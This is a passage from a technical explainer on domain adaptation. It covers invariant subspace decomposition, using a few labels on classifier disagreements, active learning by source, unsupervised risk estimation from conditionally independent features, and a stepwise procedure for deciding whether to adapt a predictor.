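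The method also requires at least three labelers whose errors are independent given the label, and each must always be more accurate than chance. A labeler that used color with its old meaning would be less accurate than chance after a reversal. If the domain changed from world A to world B, shape and color would still agree on 70% of images, so no window rule that uses only those two features could detect the change.

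Resetting is easy with Algorithm 1 because each new fit starts from the same unchanged stable predictor. Errors from one window therefore do not carry over to the next, whereas they can when a model keeps training on its own predictions.

### Adapting the changing part with recent labels

Sometimes labels do arrive, but late or in small numbers. Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2024), in *Invariant Subspace Decomposition*, deal with this case for linear models that predict a number. They write the coefficients at time $t$ as

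$$\gamma_t = \beta^{\text{inv}} + \delta_t,$$

where $\beta^{\text{inv}}$ never changes and $\delta_t$ does. The method (ISD) learns the fixed part from a long labeled history and the changing part from a short window of recent labeled cases.

To separate the two parts, ISD first estimates how the features vary together in many historical periods. It then looks for a single rotation of the features that splits them into blocks, with features in different blocks uncorrelated in every period. The blocks whose coefficients stay constant form the invariant part. These blocks can be combinations of features, so no individual feature has to be stable.

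The advantage is that the recent labels have fewer coefficients to determine. If the noise variance is $\sigma^2$, no method that uses only $m$ recent cases can guarantee an expected squared prediction error below $\sigma^2 p/m$ for $p$ features. Theorem 3 in the paper replaces this with a bound of the order

$$\frac{\dim(\text{invariant part})}{\text{number of historical cases}} + \frac{\dim(\text{changing part})}{m}.$$

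With 10 features, a seven-dimensional invariant part, a very long history and 15 recent labels, the error falls from roughly $0.67\sigma^2$ to $0.2\sigma^2$, ignoring constants. The theorem assumes that the developer knows which part is invariant. In simulations with these dimensions and 6,000 historical cases, ISD clearly beat ordinary regression on the recent data for windows of 15 and 20 cases, but the two became comparable as the window grew toward 100.

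A physical experiment shows both the safety and the drawback of relying on the invariant part. A sensor measured light from two small LEDs and from a main source that shone through two polarizers. Changing the angle between the polarizers changed only the main source's effect, because the LED light did not pass through them. Lazzaretto and colleagues used 7,000 measurements as the history and 1,000 later ones as the test. The table gives the share of the sensor's variance that each model explained. A negative value means the model did worse than a constant prediction.

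| Model fitted to the history | History | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant part only | 0.019 | 0.062 |
| Ordinary regression | 0.558 | −10.703 |
| Maximin, which optimizes the worst period in the history | 0.477 | −2.194 |

The invariant part was the only safe choice without new labels, but it explained very little of the variance. With a window of eight recent labeled measurements, ISD explained the most, though only slightly more than ordinary regression on the same measurements. The theorem would predict a small advantage, since only one of the three dimensions was invariant.

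Lazzaretto and colleagues say the main limitation of ISD is finding the invariant part, because both steps are sensitive to noise and need a large history. ISD is also limited in diagnosis from symptoms, because it needs the invariant and changing parts to be uncorrelated overall, whereas complementarity requires independence given the label. In the digit example, shape and color are correlated because both depend on the label. Neither of their two uncorrelated combinations has the same coefficient before and after color reverses, so ISD would find no invariant part.

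### What a few labels buy

Labels are most useful where the adapted and stable classifiers give different answers. For a binary label, if they disagree on a share $D$ of cases and the adapted one is right in a share $x$ of those, adaptation changes accuracy by

$$D\,(2x-1).$$

The developer can measure $D$ without labels. Only $x$ is missing, and estimating it requires neither complementarity nor stability nor calibration.

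In the two-worlds example, $D$ is 30%, and color is right in 75% of the disagreements in world A and 25% in world B. The developer can label 11 randomly chosen disagreements and follow whichever feature is right more often, which picks the wrong world about 3% of the time. The error rate would be 10% with five labels and 0.6% with 21. The developer can also label one disagreement at a time and stop when one feature has been right three more times than the other. This takes fewer than six labels on average and has an error rate of 3.6%.

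A developer who labeled images at random, instead of choosing the disagreements, would need to label about 37 to find 11 disagreements. Real domains also have more than two possibilities. If color were right in 60% of the disagreements, a vote over 11 labels would pick the wrong feature about a quarter of the time. The vote is least reliable when the two features are about equally accurate, but the wrong choice then lowers accuracy less, in this case by six points instead of 15.

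These labels are enough to determine the decisions but not the probabilities, which are too high in world B when shape and color agree. A doctor who acts on the probabilities should therefore also label some cases where the two agree. Out of 20 such cases, the shared prediction should be right in about 19 in world A and about 15 in world B.

With more labels, the developer can fit the unstable features directly instead of using pseudo-labels. A simple way to do this is to retrain the last layer of an ordinary network. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* cites work in which this beat more elaborate robust methods on benchmarks with spurious correlations. Retraining the last layer requires the network's features to contain the useful information, but it doesn't require a stable predictor or complementary features.

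However, the last layer may have many weights to fit. The ResNet-18 used in the PACS experiments feeds 512 numbers into it, and ten labels cannot determine 512 weights without strong assumptions. This may be why fine-tuning on ten labels barely helped ERM in Jiang and Veitch's synthetic-data experiments, while ACTIR, which had already separated the unstable features, gained more than 14 points. Retraining the last layer is probably better with hundreds of labels or more, and adapting only the unstable part is better with ten.

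### Choosing which cases to label

In active learning, an algorithm selects cases for an expert to label. The usual advice is to use uncertainty sampling, which selects the cases where the model is least certain. Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, explain why this can fail when the model relies on an unstable feature. If nearly all the labeled waterbirds appear on water, a classifier may be confidently wrong about waterbirds on land. Uncertainty sampling then skips those images and selects others that the classifier already gets right.

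In the digit example, uncertainty sampling would work for deciding whether to adapt, because the adapted predictor is least confident on exactly the cases where shape and color disagree. But it would never check the cases where they agree, and the predictor is badly overconfident on those in world B. Selecting cases where the adapted and stable classifiers disagree is safer, because it also finds those where the adapted classifier is confidently wrong and the stable one is right.

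Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues instead average the model's uncertainty over each source, such as a camera or region, and request labels from the sources with the highest averages. An average is less sensitive to badly calibrated individual cases. Sampling every source equally would be wasteful, because some sources may be nearly identical. Photographs from Spain and Portugal could show much the same birds in the same settings, while those from Iceland differ. They report better accuracy across subpopulations. A developer with several new hospitals and a small budget could use this method to choose which hospitals' images to label first, although high uncertainty could also mean that a hospital's images are blurred.

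### Checks that need no labels

Even without labels, some evidence can count against adapting. The table applies four checks to the adapted predictor in the two worlds.

| Check | Assumption | Result in both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected probability lies between 0 and 1 | The stable predictor is calibrated in the target | 0.90, no warning |
| Average confidence as an estimate of accuracy | The adapted predictor is calibrated in the target | 90%, but the true accuracy is 90% or 60% |
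| Accuracy on held-out training data | The target resembles the training domains | Cannot detect a change |
| Disagreement with the stable predictor | The stable predictor's error rate is unchanged | Error is at least 5%, but the true error is 10% or 40% |

None of the four checks distinguishes world A from world B, because the two worlds have identical unlabeled data. The range check is also weaker when the stable predictor is less accurate. With 400 green images and a stable accuracy of 55%, the standard error of the corrected value is 0.25, so only values above 1.5 are clear warnings.

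A third group of features makes a stronger check possible. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) shows how to estimate a model's error from unlabeled data if the model's features fall into three groups that are independent given the label, and the model's loss breaks down into a part for each group. The method does not require the training and target data to be similar. The error is not identifiable with only two groups, but Algorithm 1 can use two features because the relationship between one of them and the label is already known.

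For balanced binary labels, the idea reduces to a short formula, which Mazzetto and colleagues also use. Let $c_{ij}$ be the share of cases where features $i$ and $j$ agree minus the share where they disagree. If their errors are independent given the label and equally common in both classes, then $c_{ij} = (2p_i-1)(2p_j-1)$, where $p_i$ is the accuracy of feature $i$. Three features give three such equations, so

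$$(2p_1-1)^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}.$$

Suppose the digits have a third feature that is right 80% of the time, with errors independent of both shape and color given the label. It agrees with shape on 65% of images in both worlds. It agrees with color on 74% of images in world A and 56% in world B. In world A, the formula correctly gives accuracies of 75% for shape and 90% for color. In world B, the formula gives 100% for shape, which contradicts the 75% known from training, so the developer learns that some features have correlated errors.

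The developer can even recover color's true accuracy in world B without using the misleading agreement between shape and color. Shape's known accuracy and its agreement with the third feature imply that the third feature is right 80% of the time. The third feature's agreement with color then implies that color is right 60% of the time.

The third feature helps only because the developer assumes that it is independent of the others given the label. If it were another noisy copy of shape, or if image blur affected all three features, the estimates could be wrong again. The developer also can't detect a swap of the two classes from agreement alone. Steinhardt and Liang therefore assume that the model's predictions still match the right classes on average, which a stable predictor can ensure.

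One experiment tested the method on digit images designed to satisfy its assumption. Each image combined pixels from three different pictures of the same digit, and the target images were darker away from the center. The error estimates were accurate even under strong darkening. The adapted model did worse than the unadapted one when the darkening was slight but much better when it was severe. So even when the assumption holds by design, estimation error can outweigh the benefit of adapting to a small shift.

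### A decision procedure

The following steps combine these results and assume a binary label. They are not a published method, and the sources do not test them as a whole.

1. Test the stable predictor on the labeled training domains, as described for pretrained teachers, and do not use it to adapt if it fails. If the stable features are effects of the label, correct for a changed base rate first.
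2. Separate the target data by hospital, camera or period wherever records allow, and treat each group as its own domain.
3. Run one round of Algorithm 1 without using its output for decisions. Record the corrected probabilities before clipping, along with their standard errors. Keep the stable predictor if the values are clearly out of range, or if the estimated gain is small compared with its uncertainty.
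4. If there is a third group of features that plausibly has independent errors, compare its agreement with the other two. Keep the stable predictor if the implied accuracies contradict what is known from training.
5. Label randomly chosen cases where the adapted and stable classifiers disagree. About a dozen is enough to detect a large gain or loss. Adapt if the adapted classifier is right in a clear majority of them, and label some agreements as well if anyone will act on the probabilities.
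6. If labels are impossible to get, adapt only when there is a reason from outside the data to believe in complementarity, such as knowledge of how the features arise. In the two-worlds example, the possible gain and loss are equal, so the developer should be more than 50% sure of world A, and considerably more if a drop in accuracy is worse than a missed improvement.
7. After adapting, repeat the process on recent data and return to the stable predictor whenever a check fails. Keep labeling a few disagreements from time to time, because a change from world A to world B leaves the unlabeled data exactly as they were.
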